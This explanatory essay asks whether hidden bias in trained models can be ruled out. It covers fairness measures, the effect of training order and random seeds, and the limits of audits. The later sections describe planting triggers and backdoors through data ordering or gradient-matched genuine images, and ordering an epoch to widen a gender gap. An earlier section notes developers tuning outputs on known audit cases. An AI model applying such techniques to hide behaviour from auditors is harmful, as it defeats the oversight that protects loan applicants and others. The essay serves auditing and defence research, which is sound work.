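# Whether hidden bias in machine-learning systems can be ruled out

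## What hidden bias is and what ruling it out would mean

Machine learning is a way of making a program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan collects records of past borrowers, and a training procedure turns those records into a model that scores new applicants. The model can treat men and women, or two otherwise similar people, differently without the bank knowing, and this is hidden bias whether somebody planted it or it arose by accident. Unfair records are one well-known cause, but work in computer security has added the more awkward possibility that a model may be biased even if the records are fair.

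Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge, gave an example in April 2021. Suppose a company wants a credit-scoring system that is secretly sexist, but also wants to be able to claim that it trained the system fairly. It assembles financial records that represent the whole population, then starts the training on ten rich men and ten poor women from those records, because the first examples have an outsized influence. An inspector who checks the records will find nothing wrong with them, and even the first twenty will look balanced to someone counting only men and women.

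This example was hypothetical, introduced with "Suppose", and the post reports no experiment on credit data. The research behind the post, *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021), tested the attacks on two image datasets and one of news articles, and left fairness to future work. It is also doubtful that the earliest examples matter most, since *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) found that the latest ones drive the difference between groups.

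The example still poses a problem for anyone who has to inspect a model, as Cory Doctorow explained in Pluralistic's *Attacking machine learning training by re-ordering data* (2022). He argued that fairness auditors, who had concentrated on the training data, would now have to check its order too, and that the European Union's plans for regulating AI dealt only with the data. He knew of ways to tell whether a given record had been used to train a model, but of none to work out the training order from the finished model, so a regulator who suspected tampering would have to rely on the suspect's own account. *Fresh in memory* (2025) suggests that some of that order may be recoverable from language models.

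### How a model learns from examples

A model of this kind is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A loan model takes the fields of an application, such as income, age and the amount requested, and outputs a score. The bank approves applicants whose score is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights so that the scores fit past borrowers' repayment records.

The search needs a measure of error, the loss. For a loan model the loss is large when a defaulter gets a high score and small when score and outcome agree. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small move of all the weights against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over every record before every move would take far too long on a large data set. Practitioners therefore take a small batch of records, compute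 the gradient on those alone, move the weights, and go on to the next batch. With $\theta_k$ for the weights before step $k$, $L_k$ for the average loss on the batch at that step, and $\eta$ for the step size (the learning rate), the rule is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k).$$

This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. One full pass through the records is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs. Ganesh and colleagues ran 300, with batches of 128 records.

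Random selection justifies the shortcut because, if every batch is equally likely to come next, the gradient on a batch equals, on average, the gradient on the whole data set. The gradient on any single batch can still be far from that average. The twenty borrowers in the Cambridge example are such a batch. If the rich repay and the poor default, gender alone predicts repayment in that batch, and the step pushes the weights toward using gender or anything correlated with it. The update rule doesn't check that the batches came in random order, and Shumailov and colleagues observe that developers rarely test or enforce this.

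Ordinary training uses randomness at two points. Before the first step, the program gives the weights random starting values, because units that started identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. Then it shuffles the records at each epoch. A computer derives both the starting values and the shuffles from a seed, a number that a generator expands into a long series of random-looking choices. Choosing the seed therefore determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

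### Measuring a difference between groups

Deleting the gender column from a bank's data does not rule out bias. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and explains that other fields often predict the missing one. The alternative is to compute a group gap from the decisions, which is the difference between two groups in some stated rate. Much of the literature uses three measures.

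- **Demographic parity** holds when the bank approves the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity** looks only at people who would repay, and holds when the bank approves the same share of them in each group. That share is the true positive rate.
- **Average odds** also takes in the false positive rate, the share of people who would default but get a loan anyway. It is half the sum of the two absolute gaps, in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

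The invented figures below show two loan models. Both treat men identically and differ only in how many creditworthy women they approve.

| | Men (both models) | Women, model 1 | Women, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| Would default | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Would repay, approved | 450 | 490 | 630 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 60 | 60 |
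| Approval rate | 55% | 55% | 69% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Model 1 satisfies demographic parity exactly, but it rejects 30 of every 100 women who would have repaid and 10 of every 100 such men. The equal-opportunity gap is therefore 20 percentage points, and the average odds gap is (20 + 0)/2 = 10 points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it allows such gaps. A lender can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This may happen without ill will when there is little training data on one group.

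Model 2 reduces the equal-opportunity and average-odds gaps to zero but opens a 14-point gap in approval rates. Men now get loans at 0.797 times the rate of women, just short of the "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention from the legal literature.

No better choice of numbers would have avoided this. A group's approval rate is $p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR$, where $p$ is its base rate, the share of the group that would repay. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times $(TPR - FPR)$, here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model cannot tell repayers from defaulters. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage lender that meets both standards without telling them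 apart, preselecting 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who do not in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves more generally that no finite checklist of such measures can certify fairness, because whenever the two groups' data differ, some further measure will show a gap. "Free of bias" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure.

The measures also differ in the data an auditor needs. Checking demographic parity requires only the decisions. Checking the other two also requires knowing who would have repaid, which a bank does not normally learn about the people it refused.

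### Accident or design, standing or triggered

Schneier on Security's *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data* (2022) reprinted the credit example, and a reader asked in the comments what would happen if a random order happened to pick ten men first. The update rule depends on which records arrive and when, but not on why they arrived in that order. If an unlucky shuffle and a rigged one give the same sequence, training from the same starting weights produces the same model, and the refused applicant is equally worse off.

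Unlike accidental bias, deliberate bias can be adapted to the test meant to find it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows which cases an auditor will try can adjust the outputs on those cases and leave the fault in place. A check that works well for accidental bias may therefore be of little use for deliberate bias.

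Biases also differ in when they appear. Standing bias appears on ordinary inputs. Model 1 in the table has it, and anyone with enough ordinary applications and their outcomes can measure it. Triggered bias appears only when an input carries a particular mark or pattern, called the trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm, called Snoogle, to train its loan model. The bank tests the model on records it has held back and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. It can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers how to change a few insignificant digits, say in the amount requested, so that the model approves their loans. Nobody else's application is affected. The backdoor favours individual customers, but if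 Snoogle sold the service only to men, the same mechanism would discriminate between groups.

Triggers can exist without anyone planting them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that honestly trained classifiers commonly have adversarial examples, inputs on which a tiny change flips the decision. With a backdoor, someone holds a key that lets them produce such changes at will.

### What an auditor gets to see

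How much an auditor can find out depends on what the developer provides. With output access, usually called black-box access in the literature, the auditor can only send applications to the model and read its decisions. Weight access, or white-box access, also gives the auditor all the model's weights. The auditor can then use gradients to direct the search for inputs that flip a decision, rather than relying on trial and error. The auditor can also study the model's internal workings or train it further to see what emerges. The training record consists of the data, code, seeds, data order and intermediate versions of the model saved during training.

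The training record is part of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which also covers documentation and the developer's own test results. They treat this access as a separate permission that does not include the right to query the model. There is still a case for ranking a complete training record as the highest form of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) suggests ranking forms of access by how close they would bring an auditor to reproducing the system from scratch if resources were not a constraint, and a complete record comes closest. The same paper defends output access as the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the system actually in use.

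Developers have reasons to give auditors less access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and a bank's training data contains its customers' financial information. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Its plausibility depends on what the auditor is trying to verify.

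### Three meanings of "ruled out"

A bank that announces it has ruled out hidden bias in its loan model could be making any of three claims.

The *gap claim* is that a particular difference between groups, measured on a specified population, is below a specified bound. For example, a bank might claim that the true positive rates for men and women among this year's applicants differ by less than two percentage points. The claim is about an average, so a few unusual applications cannot make it false. It no longer applies if the bank starts lending to a different population.

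The *no-trigger claim* is that no input switches on a hidden behaviour. It covers every application that anyone could submit, including those that no honest customer would. A form with ten fields and a hundred possible entries in each allows 10<sup>20</sup> different applications, which is too many to test. Finding no hidden behaviour in a million of them is very weak evidence against a trigger that somebody deliberately made rare.

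The *clean-training claim* is that nobody manipulated the training. It may be impossible to tell from the finished model whether this is true, because a fair shuffle could have produced any order of the records that a cheat might choose. Confirming that the agreed algorithm was run on the agreed data does not settle it either. In one of their constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues plant a backdoor by tampering only with the algorithm's random choices.

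None of the three implies another, and the loan example can be arranged to make each of them true alone.

If Snoogle's model treats men and women alike on ordinary applications, the gap claim is true, and the bank's tests will support it. The no-trigger claim is still false, because anyone can get a loan by using the right digits. The clean-training claim is also false.

In the Cambridge post's hypothetical, a company begins training its model with data on rich men and poor women. If the trick worked, women who would have repaid would get fewer loans, so the gap claim would be false. The clean-training claim would also be false, because somebody rigged the order of the data. But the no-trigger claim would be true, because the model has no secret mark or key, and an auditor who searched only for backdoors would pass it.

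Finally, suppose everyone at a bank is honest. The bank shuffles its records properly and trains a model on them unaltered, but the records include few women, so the model is poor at recognising women who will repay. By coincidence, one branch with unusually reliable customers used a form that added an odd number of cents to every amount requested, and the model learned to approve requests with odd cents. The clean-training claim is true, but the gap claim is false. The no-trigger claim is also false, because anyone can get a loan by requesting an amount with odd cents.

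## Why the order of training data changes a model's bias

Suppose an honest bank trains its loan model twice on the same records with the same settings, but shuffles the records differently each time. It will get two slightly different models, and one may have a noticeably larger gap between men and women than the other. This happens because each training step computes its gradient at the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch.

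### Two batches in either order

Take two batches, A and B, and start from weights $\theta$. Training on A and then on B gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_A(\theta), \qquad \theta'' = \theta' - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta').$$

The second step uses B's gradient at $\theta'$, where A's step left the weights, and not at $\theta$. A first-order approximation shows what difference this makes:

$$\nabla L_B(\theta') \approx \nabla L_B(\theta) + H_B(\theta)\,(\theta'-\theta) = \nabla L_B(\theta) - \eta\,H_B(\theta)\,\nabla L_A(\theta).$$

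Here $H_B$ is the curvature of B's loss (its Hessian), a square table giving the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. Putting this into the second step, with everything now evaluated at the starting point, gives

$$\theta''_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta\,(\nabla L_A + \nabla L_B) + \eta^2 H_B \nabla L_A.$$

The part multiplied by $\eta$ is the same in either order. The last term is the learning rate squared, times the curvature of the later batch's loss, times the gradient of the earlier batch's loss. If B comes first, this term becomes $\eta^2 H_A \nabla L_B$, so the two endpoints differ by $\eta^2(H_B\nabla L_A - H_A\nabla L_B)$. LeDoux derives the term this way in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) and credits it to earlier work on optimisation theory.

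The order of training data matters even in a model with a single weight, $\theta$. Let $L_A = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and $L_B = \tfrac32(\theta+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1 and three times as curved. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after the first step | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Gradient at the second step | 3.3 | −1.3 |
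| Weight after the second step | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Part that ignores order | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Second-order term | −0.03 | +0.03 |

The expansion is exact here because the curvature of each loss is constant. Batch A's step moves the weight away from −1, so B's gradient is larger than it would have been at the start. Likewise, when B goes first, its step makes A's gradient larger.

Suppose $\theta$ is the weight that a loan model puts on an entry more common in women's applications, such as part-time work. A difference of 0.06 between the two models shifts the score of everyone with that entry by the same small amount. Most decisions stay the same, but some applicants just above the threshold in one model fall below it in the other, and most of them are women.

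More training does not remove the difference. If the program keeps alternating A and B at the same learning rate, the weight at the end of each round settles at −0.62 when B comes last and at −0.46 when A comes last, although the combined loss is lowest at −0.50. The starting value soon stops mattering because each round multiplies its influence by 0.63, leaving about 1% after ten rounds. A learning rate of 0.01 would bring the two final weights to −0.511 and −0.496, but training would be much slower.

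### Why shuffling cancels only part of the effect

For a longer sequence of $N$ batches, Shumailov and colleagues give the same expansion with one correction for every pair:

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} H_j\nabla L_k + O(N^3\eta^3).$$

An epoch of 1,070 batches contains about 572,000 pairs. The error in the last term grows quickly with $N$, so the formula explains the mechanism over a short stretch of training but cannot predict the outcome of a whole run.

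A random shuffle is equally likely to put either member of a pair first. Averaged over all shuffles, the pair contributes $\tfrac12\eta^2(H_B\nabla L_A + H_A\nabla L_B)$, which favours neither order. Any one shuffle departs from that average, in one direction for some pairs and in the opposite direction for others, and most of these departures cancel. Their sum behaves like a random walk, growing with the square root of the number of steps. If a program repeats one order in every epoch, the departures point the same way each time, and their sum grows in proportion to the number of epochs. If one epoch leaves a departure of size 1, a hundred fresh shuffles would leave about 10 and a hundred repeats of one order would leave 100, provided later training did not undo the earlier effect.

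LeDoux tested the effect of repeating the same data order by training a small network to add numbers modulo 9,973 from 300,000 examples, about 0.3% of the possible sums. With either of two fixed orders, repeated every epoch, the network reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen sums, after 487 epochs with one and 659 with the other. When the examples were reshuffled every epoch, accuracy was only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. One of the two fixed orders was a random shuffle, made once and reused. On an easier version, with a much smaller prime modulus and about a quarter of all sums in the training set, the network also learned with reshuffling, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster.

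The task is artificial and involves no groups of people, and the preprint is by an independent researcher. But the result suggests that order matters most where there are too few examples to determine the answer, and data sets usually have the fewest examples of minority groups. LeDoux also estimates that the order-dependent part makes up about 85% of the size of each epoch's total gradient, even under fresh shuffling. An effect that large takes many steps to cancel out, and no later batches offset the effect of the last ones before training stops.

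### How much of a group gap is chance

Ganesh and colleagues measured the effect on group gaps directly. They used three tasks: predicting whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 (195,665 people), predicting whether a Californian has a job (378,817 people), and deciding whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling (202,599 images). For each task, they trained a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units and computed the average odds gap between women and men. In the photograph task, a larger pretrained network first converted the images into lists of numbers, which the small network took as input.

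They trained 50 networks per condition. In one condition the starting weights varied, but all 50 runs used the same sequence of shuffles, with a new shuffle each epoch. In another the starting weights stayed fixed and the data order varied. Accuracy had settled by epoch 100, so they recorded average odds after every epoch from 100 to 300 and calculated how closely these series correlated between pairs of runs.

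| Task | Same order, different starting weights | Same starting weights, different order |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Two networks that received the training data in the same order had gaps that rose and fell together, epoch by epoch, even though they had started from different weights. The gaps were almost uncorrelated when the networks shared starting weights but received the data in different orders. On the income task, the correlations for the same order and for different orders were 0.94 and 0.05 for equal opportunity, and 0.96 and 0.03 for demographic parity. The pattern also held with smaller batches, a higher learning rate and a larger network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, weakened it somewhat, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.13 at a dropout rate of 30%.

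Overall performance hardly changed in any of these experiments. The gap is much less stable because it depends on small groups. In the income data, women earning over $50,000 were the smallest of the four combinations of gender and income, and their predictions were almost twice as likely as those of any other combination to change at least once after epoch 100. Under two separate methods of estimating a network's uncertainty, the smaller groups also had more predictions that were highly uncertain. An uncertain prediction lies near the threshold, where a small change in the weights can flip it. Each flip also has a larger effect on the rate of a small group. Ten flipped decisions among 200 women can change their rate by five percentage points, but the same ten among 10,000 people change overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a point.

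To find out which part of the sequence matters, Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks from different runs and epochs and trained them all further on the same series of batches. The longer the series, the closer together their gaps became, and within a single epoch the networks had nearly the same gap whatever their history. If the batches came from the end of an epoch that had left another network with a small gap, all the networks moved toward a small gap, and likewise for a large gap. The researchers later chose an epoch's final batches deliberately to get this effect. One run extended to 3,000 epochs never settled, like the one-weight example. Larger batches or a lower learning rate made training steadier, but those networks learned more slowly and did not reach the same performance even after 1,000 epochs.

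If only the recent batches matter, each epoch of one long run is almost like a separate run, and an auditor could estimate the spread across runs from that run alone. The comparison supported this. The cumulative distributions of average odds over epochs 100 to 300 of one run and over 200 separate runs differed by at most 0.07 at any point, and a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.712). This does not prove that the distributions are identical, but training one model and saving fifty versions of it takes about a fiftieth as much computation as training fifty models.

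This shortcut depends on the network having converged and continuing to train on the same data. Developers often pretrain a language model in roughly one pass over the data, with a learning rate that shrinks toward the end, so its intermediate versions differ in how much they have learned as well as in which data they were trained on last.

### How far this carries to language models

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) produced the first large set of language models differing only by chance. For *The MultiBERTs*, they trained Google's BERT model from scratch 25 times, changing the starting weights and the order of the training data. On each model they built a system that decides whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score was the correlation between the system's gender leaning for each occupation and the actual share of men and women in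 that occupation in the United States. Accuracy stayed at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, while the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Researchers using different models from the set might therefore have reported anything from almost no stereotyping to a great deal.

In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) turned the 25 models into document-search models, shuffling the data differently for each. The models had identical training loss, but their scores on search benchmarks varied widely, and the best model on one data set could do badly on another. The search models showed a gender gap, which remained after the researchers removed gender information from the models' internal representations. They concluded that the gap came from the queries or the documents, so part of a measured gap may come from the test rather than the model.

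The same doubt applies to the largest recent study to train language models from scratch. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent, apart from two runs in which the training loss had spiked. Answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed much less, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At that kappa, two models that spread their answers evenly over four options would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

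Gender-bias scores also varied widely between the seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects small and poorly made tests more than real differences in bias. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because all the models took the same tests, so luck in the choice of questions cannot by itself make their scores differ. But when models give two sentences nearly equal probability, they can differ in which one they rate higher, and a few such cases can produce a large difference in scores on a short test. The release includes models of one size that differ only in their data or only in their starting weights, so other researchers could repeat the comparison that Ganesh and colleagues made.

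The clearest evidence separating the effect of the training seed from the effect of the choice of test data comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a pretrained speech language model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, each with a different seed. The share of words the model got wrong for Black and African American speakers, the group with the highest error rate, varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The usual margin of error, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. The six models' error rates were within 0.04 points of one another on held-out audiobook recordings, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. Their error rates ranged over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of volunteers' recordings.

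The researchers also varied how coarsely the model compresses sound, and compared the effect of compression with that of the seed in a grid of three compression settings by three seeds. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap, and compression for 8.3%. Compression accounted for most of the variation in the gender gap (87.5%) and the age gap (90.8%). The ethnicity figure needs some caution because Ginjala and colleagues had decided in advance to keep ethnicity as their main measure only if seeds changed it at least one and a half times as much as compression did, so the main result could hardly have favoured compression. The grid also has only one run in each cell.

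All these runs began from identical weights, so the seed could act only through data order and dropout. With dropout switched off, 78% of the spread in the ethnicity gap remained, though small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic could also have contributed to it. This result agrees with what Ganesh and colleagues found in much smaller networks. A larger and more varied training set of 960 hours reduced the seed's effect, which then outweighed that of compression on 6 of 30 combinations of group and measure, down from 23. Going over the 460 hours three times slightly increased the spread.

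Other results from fine-tuning, the stage that adapts a pretrained model with a smaller data set, are more reassuring. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how fine-tuning shifts the internal representations of social groups. On two data sets, three seeds of a Llama model gave almost the same shifts, with a standard deviation of 0.003. But the measure doesn't cover decisions, and predictions near a threshold can flip without much change inside the model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports moderate variation across three seeds in cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning rather than differences between groups. Even plain accuracy varies more across seeds on some tasks than on others. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), its variance over five seeds ranged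 from 0.07 on one language task to 18.22 on another, and the paper suggests that larger data sets partly explain the stable results.

Together, these experiments support the claim that chance alters measured bias in language models, especially when the training data are limited or unrepresentative of the people the model is used on. We do not know how large the effect is in the biggest commercial models, because none of these studies pretrained a model close to that size more than once.

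### Equally accurate models that fail different people

Changing the random seed can easily change the gap in error rates between groups because models with the same accuracy can divide their errors differently. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 loan applicants, 800 men and 200 women. Model X is wrong about 80 men and 20 women, which is 10% of each group. Model Y is wrong about 60 men and 40 women, which is 7.5% of the men and 20% of the women. Both models are 90% accurate, so a bank could not use accuracy to choose between them.

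The total number of mistakes limits the error rate least for the smaller group. With 100 mistakes in total, the error rate for men can be at most 12.5%, but the rate for women can be as high as 50%.

Many equally good models can exist for one task. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and they call the collection of such models the Rashomon set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes multiplicity as both an opportunity and a concern. A developer may be able to find a fairer model without losing accuracy, and some legal scholars argue that American discrimination law could require companies to look for one. But a developer who takes the first accurate model that training produces may end up with one of the less fair ones.

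Multiplicity also affects individuals in ways that a group gap does not measure. If models X and Y make their mistakes on entirely different people, they disagree about 200 applicants, one in five. Two models can have identical gaps and still refuse different women. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a bank may find it hard to justify refusing a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. It adds that calculating exactly how many inputs such models disagree on is generally intractable, so researchers approximate the number or study only particular kinds of model. *Cross-model Fairness* (2022) mentions letting the system abstain in disputed cases as one remedy, presumably leaving a person to decide.

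Some groups have more disputed cases than others. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) examined classifiers that label online comments as toxic and found that about 68% of the comments mentioning Muslims could receive a different label depending on an arbitrary choice such as the seed, while labels for comments about other groups were mostly consistent. The 68% includes every comment on which at least some of the competing models disagree, so a single retraining would change far fewer labels. The result is still consistent with the income experiment, where predictions were least stable for the least represented people.

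Models may also make all the same decisions in different ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this procedural multiplicity and cites two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on all the data, although one relied on gender and the other on variables such as income and tax history. Any gap between groups computed from those data would be the same for both models. The difference would show only when the bank began to receive applications in which gender and income were related differently.

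### From one audited model to the next run

Sellam and colleagues distinguish a trained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it. An audit of a loan model's decisions is evidence about the artifact. It still applies as long as the bank keeps using the same weights for the same population, even if training on the data in a different order would have produced a different gap between groups. But banks retrain their models when new records come in, and each retraining runs the procedure again and may produce a different gap.

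The spread between training runs determines how much a retrained model's gap is likely to differ from the last one's. If gaps vary between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of such differences are smaller than $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\,\sigma$. Suppose the bank has promised a gap under two percentage points, has measured 1.2 points, and knows that $\sigma$ is 1 point. A model retrained from the same recipe then has a 95% chance of a gap between about −1.6 points (in favour of women) and 4 points. Without other information about the recipe, the chance that it breaks the promise is about 30%.

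Ginjala and colleagues apply the same rule to their speech models. Their ethnicity measure is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. If two systems are each trained once, their scores on this measure must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed what the seed alone can produce. They estimated the spread from only six runs and warn that such thresholds are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

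Testing the audited model more thoroughly does not narrow this range. When the same researchers enlarged their test set for accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the margin of error on one run shrank ninefold, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219. An auditor who wants to certify the recipe therefore has to test several runs, or have good evidence that intermediate versions of one run can substitute for them. The test set still matters. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT and found a significant difference when they accounted only for variation between seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also accounted for the limited number of occupations in the test (p = 0.132).

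An audit of one training run gives some evidence about the next, because the runs share their data and whatever bias the data contain. All the BERT models had bias scores above zero, and the speech models performed worst for Black and African American speakers at every level of compression. If the gap between groups in one run is large compared with the usual spread across runs, the next model will probably also perform worse for the same group. A small gap is much weaker evidence that the next one will be small.

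The bank could try to avoid this randomness by reusing the seed of the model that passed. If the data is unchanged and the arithmetic is fully repeatable, this reproduces the same model, which defeats the purpose of retraining. Once the bank adds new records, the old seed produces different batches in a different sequence, so its earlier success is no reason to expect it to do better than another seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* found no seed that did consistently better across models and tasks.

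## Biasing a model on purpose by choosing the order or the seed

Even when nobody manipulates the training, two runs on the same loan records can produce different gaps between men and women. Someone who wants a particular gap can choose the order of the training records, or train many models on randomly shuffled records and release the one whose gap suits them.

### Sorting the data to damage a model

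Shumailov and colleagues studied an attacker who sits between the stored data and the model, for instance in the software that reads files from disk or draws the random batches. The attacker does not add or change any examples and may have no access to the model. The attacker trains a smaller stand-in model on the same batches and uses its losses to guess which examples the real model finds hard. During the first epoch the attacker only collects data, and in later epochs sorts it by difficulty.

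The mildest intervention changed only the order of the batches, not their contents. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, this lowered test accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points from its normal level of about 90%. The drop reached almost 25 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, but was never much above 1 point on news articles.

The attack nearly stopped working when the program drew new batches every epoch, and accuracy then fell by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. New batches also had new random crops and rotations of each photograph, while frozen batches reused the same ones throughout. Some of the 15-point drop may therefore come from less varied images rather than the malicious order.

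Moving individual examples between batches did much more damage. If the gradients of single examples have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over a random batch of $B$ examples has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$, which is about an eleventh of $\sigma$ for a batch of 128. An attacker who sorts the examples before dividing them into batches removes most of this protection, because each batch then holds examples of similar difficulty. No CIFAR-10 model attacked this way exceeded about 35% accuracy, and the models did best in the first epoch, before the sorting began. After that, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. On news articles, accuracy fell by between about 1 and more than 50 percentage points, depending on the sorting rule.

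These results show that the order of the training data can harm a model, but a developer would soon notice an image classifier that does no better than chance. To stay hidden, a bias has to leave overall accuracy roughly unchanged.

### Planting a trigger with genuine images

The same researchers came closer to producing a hidden behaviour with another method. An SGD step depends on a batch only through its gradient, and quite different batches can have similar gradients. An attacker who wants the effect of training on doctored images can therefore look for genuine images whose combined gradient is about the same. Training on these changes the model almost as the doctored images would have, though no doctored image is used in training.

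They tried this on a network that had already trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, aiming to make it assign any image carrying a certain pattern to a category the attacker chose. The table gives the share of test images for which this worked, at the best of three batch sizes. The margins are standard deviations across target categories.

| | Flag-like pattern | White lines |
|---|---|---|
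| Genuine images, attacker has access to the model | 91% ± 13 | 34% ± 7 |
| Genuine images, attacker has no access | 68% ± 19 | 18% ± 4 |

With doctored images the success rate was above 99%, and with normal training it was about 10%, the rate expected by chance. The flag-like pattern therefore worked as a trigger, but it was less reliable at other batch sizes, where success fell as low as 69% for an attacker with access and 49% for one without. The white lines barely worked for an attacker without access. Accuracy on ordinary images was 78.5% in the most successful case and 79.6% after normal training, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

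A related experiment targeted one randomly chosen image instead of a pattern. Two of the four networks tested began classifying it in the attacker's category after three to five manipulated batches, and another did so after about fifty. The networks lost at most 10% of their accuracy.

The trigger attack changes how often the network sees each image as well as when, because it repeats some images and drops others to match the gradients. Shumailov and colleagues therefore understate the change when they describe all this as reordering the data. Someone who counted how often each image was used in each epoch could notice the difference. An attacker also can't imitate every gradient. If every genuine record moved two weights in the ratio 1 to 2, no selection of records could move them equally. The researchers expect the attack to become more effective with larger data sets, which offer more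 records to choose from.

### Moving the gap between groups

Shumailov and colleagues left fairness to future work, and Ganesh and colleagues tested it directly. They took 50 networks that had already converged on the Californian income data and trained each for one more epoch in an order they designed. They chose a fixed mix of people for the last part of the epoch, filled batches in that mix until one kind of record ran out, and put the leftover records, shuffled, at the beginning. Every record appeared exactly once.

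Suppose the training records for a loan model include 900 women, of whom 300 repaid and 600 defaulted. To end the epoch with equal numbers of each, a developer puts 300 of the defaulters first and saves the other 300 and all the repayers for last. To end it with three defaulters for every repayer, the developer puts 100 repayers first and saves the other 200 and all the defaulters for last. An inspector who counts the records finds the same 900 women either way.

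Ganesh and colleagues named two such orders EqualOrder and AdvOrder. EqualOrder ends with one high-earning woman for every low-earning one, and AdvOrder ends with one for every three low-earning women. A single epoch of EqualOrder reduced the average odds gap about as much as established bias mitigation methods did. A single epoch of AdvOrder left a wider gap than ordinary training had. Overall performance changed little in either case, but it dropped noticeably with more extreme mixes. They show the sizes of these effects only in charts.

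They also tried the two orders on networks trained with one of two bias mitigation methods. The first, reweighing, gives each record a weight that depends on how common its combination of group and outcome is. It could not counter AdvOrder, and with EqualOrder it overcorrected, leaving a large bias against men. The second adds a penalty to the loss when error rates differ between groups. The penalty grows with the gap, so it limited the damage from AdvOrder, but the gap still widened. A bank's statement that it used a mitigation method is therefore weak evidence about how biased its final model is.

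An attacker of this kind needs to rig only the last of 300 epochs, because the most recent batches largely determine the gap in these networks. Rigging an earlier epoch would probably have no lasting effect. But the rigged order looks nothing like a shuffle. In the loan example, the chance that a fair shuffle would put 100 repayers ahead of all the other women is about 1 in 10<sup>53</sup>. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the order would see at once that something was wrong.

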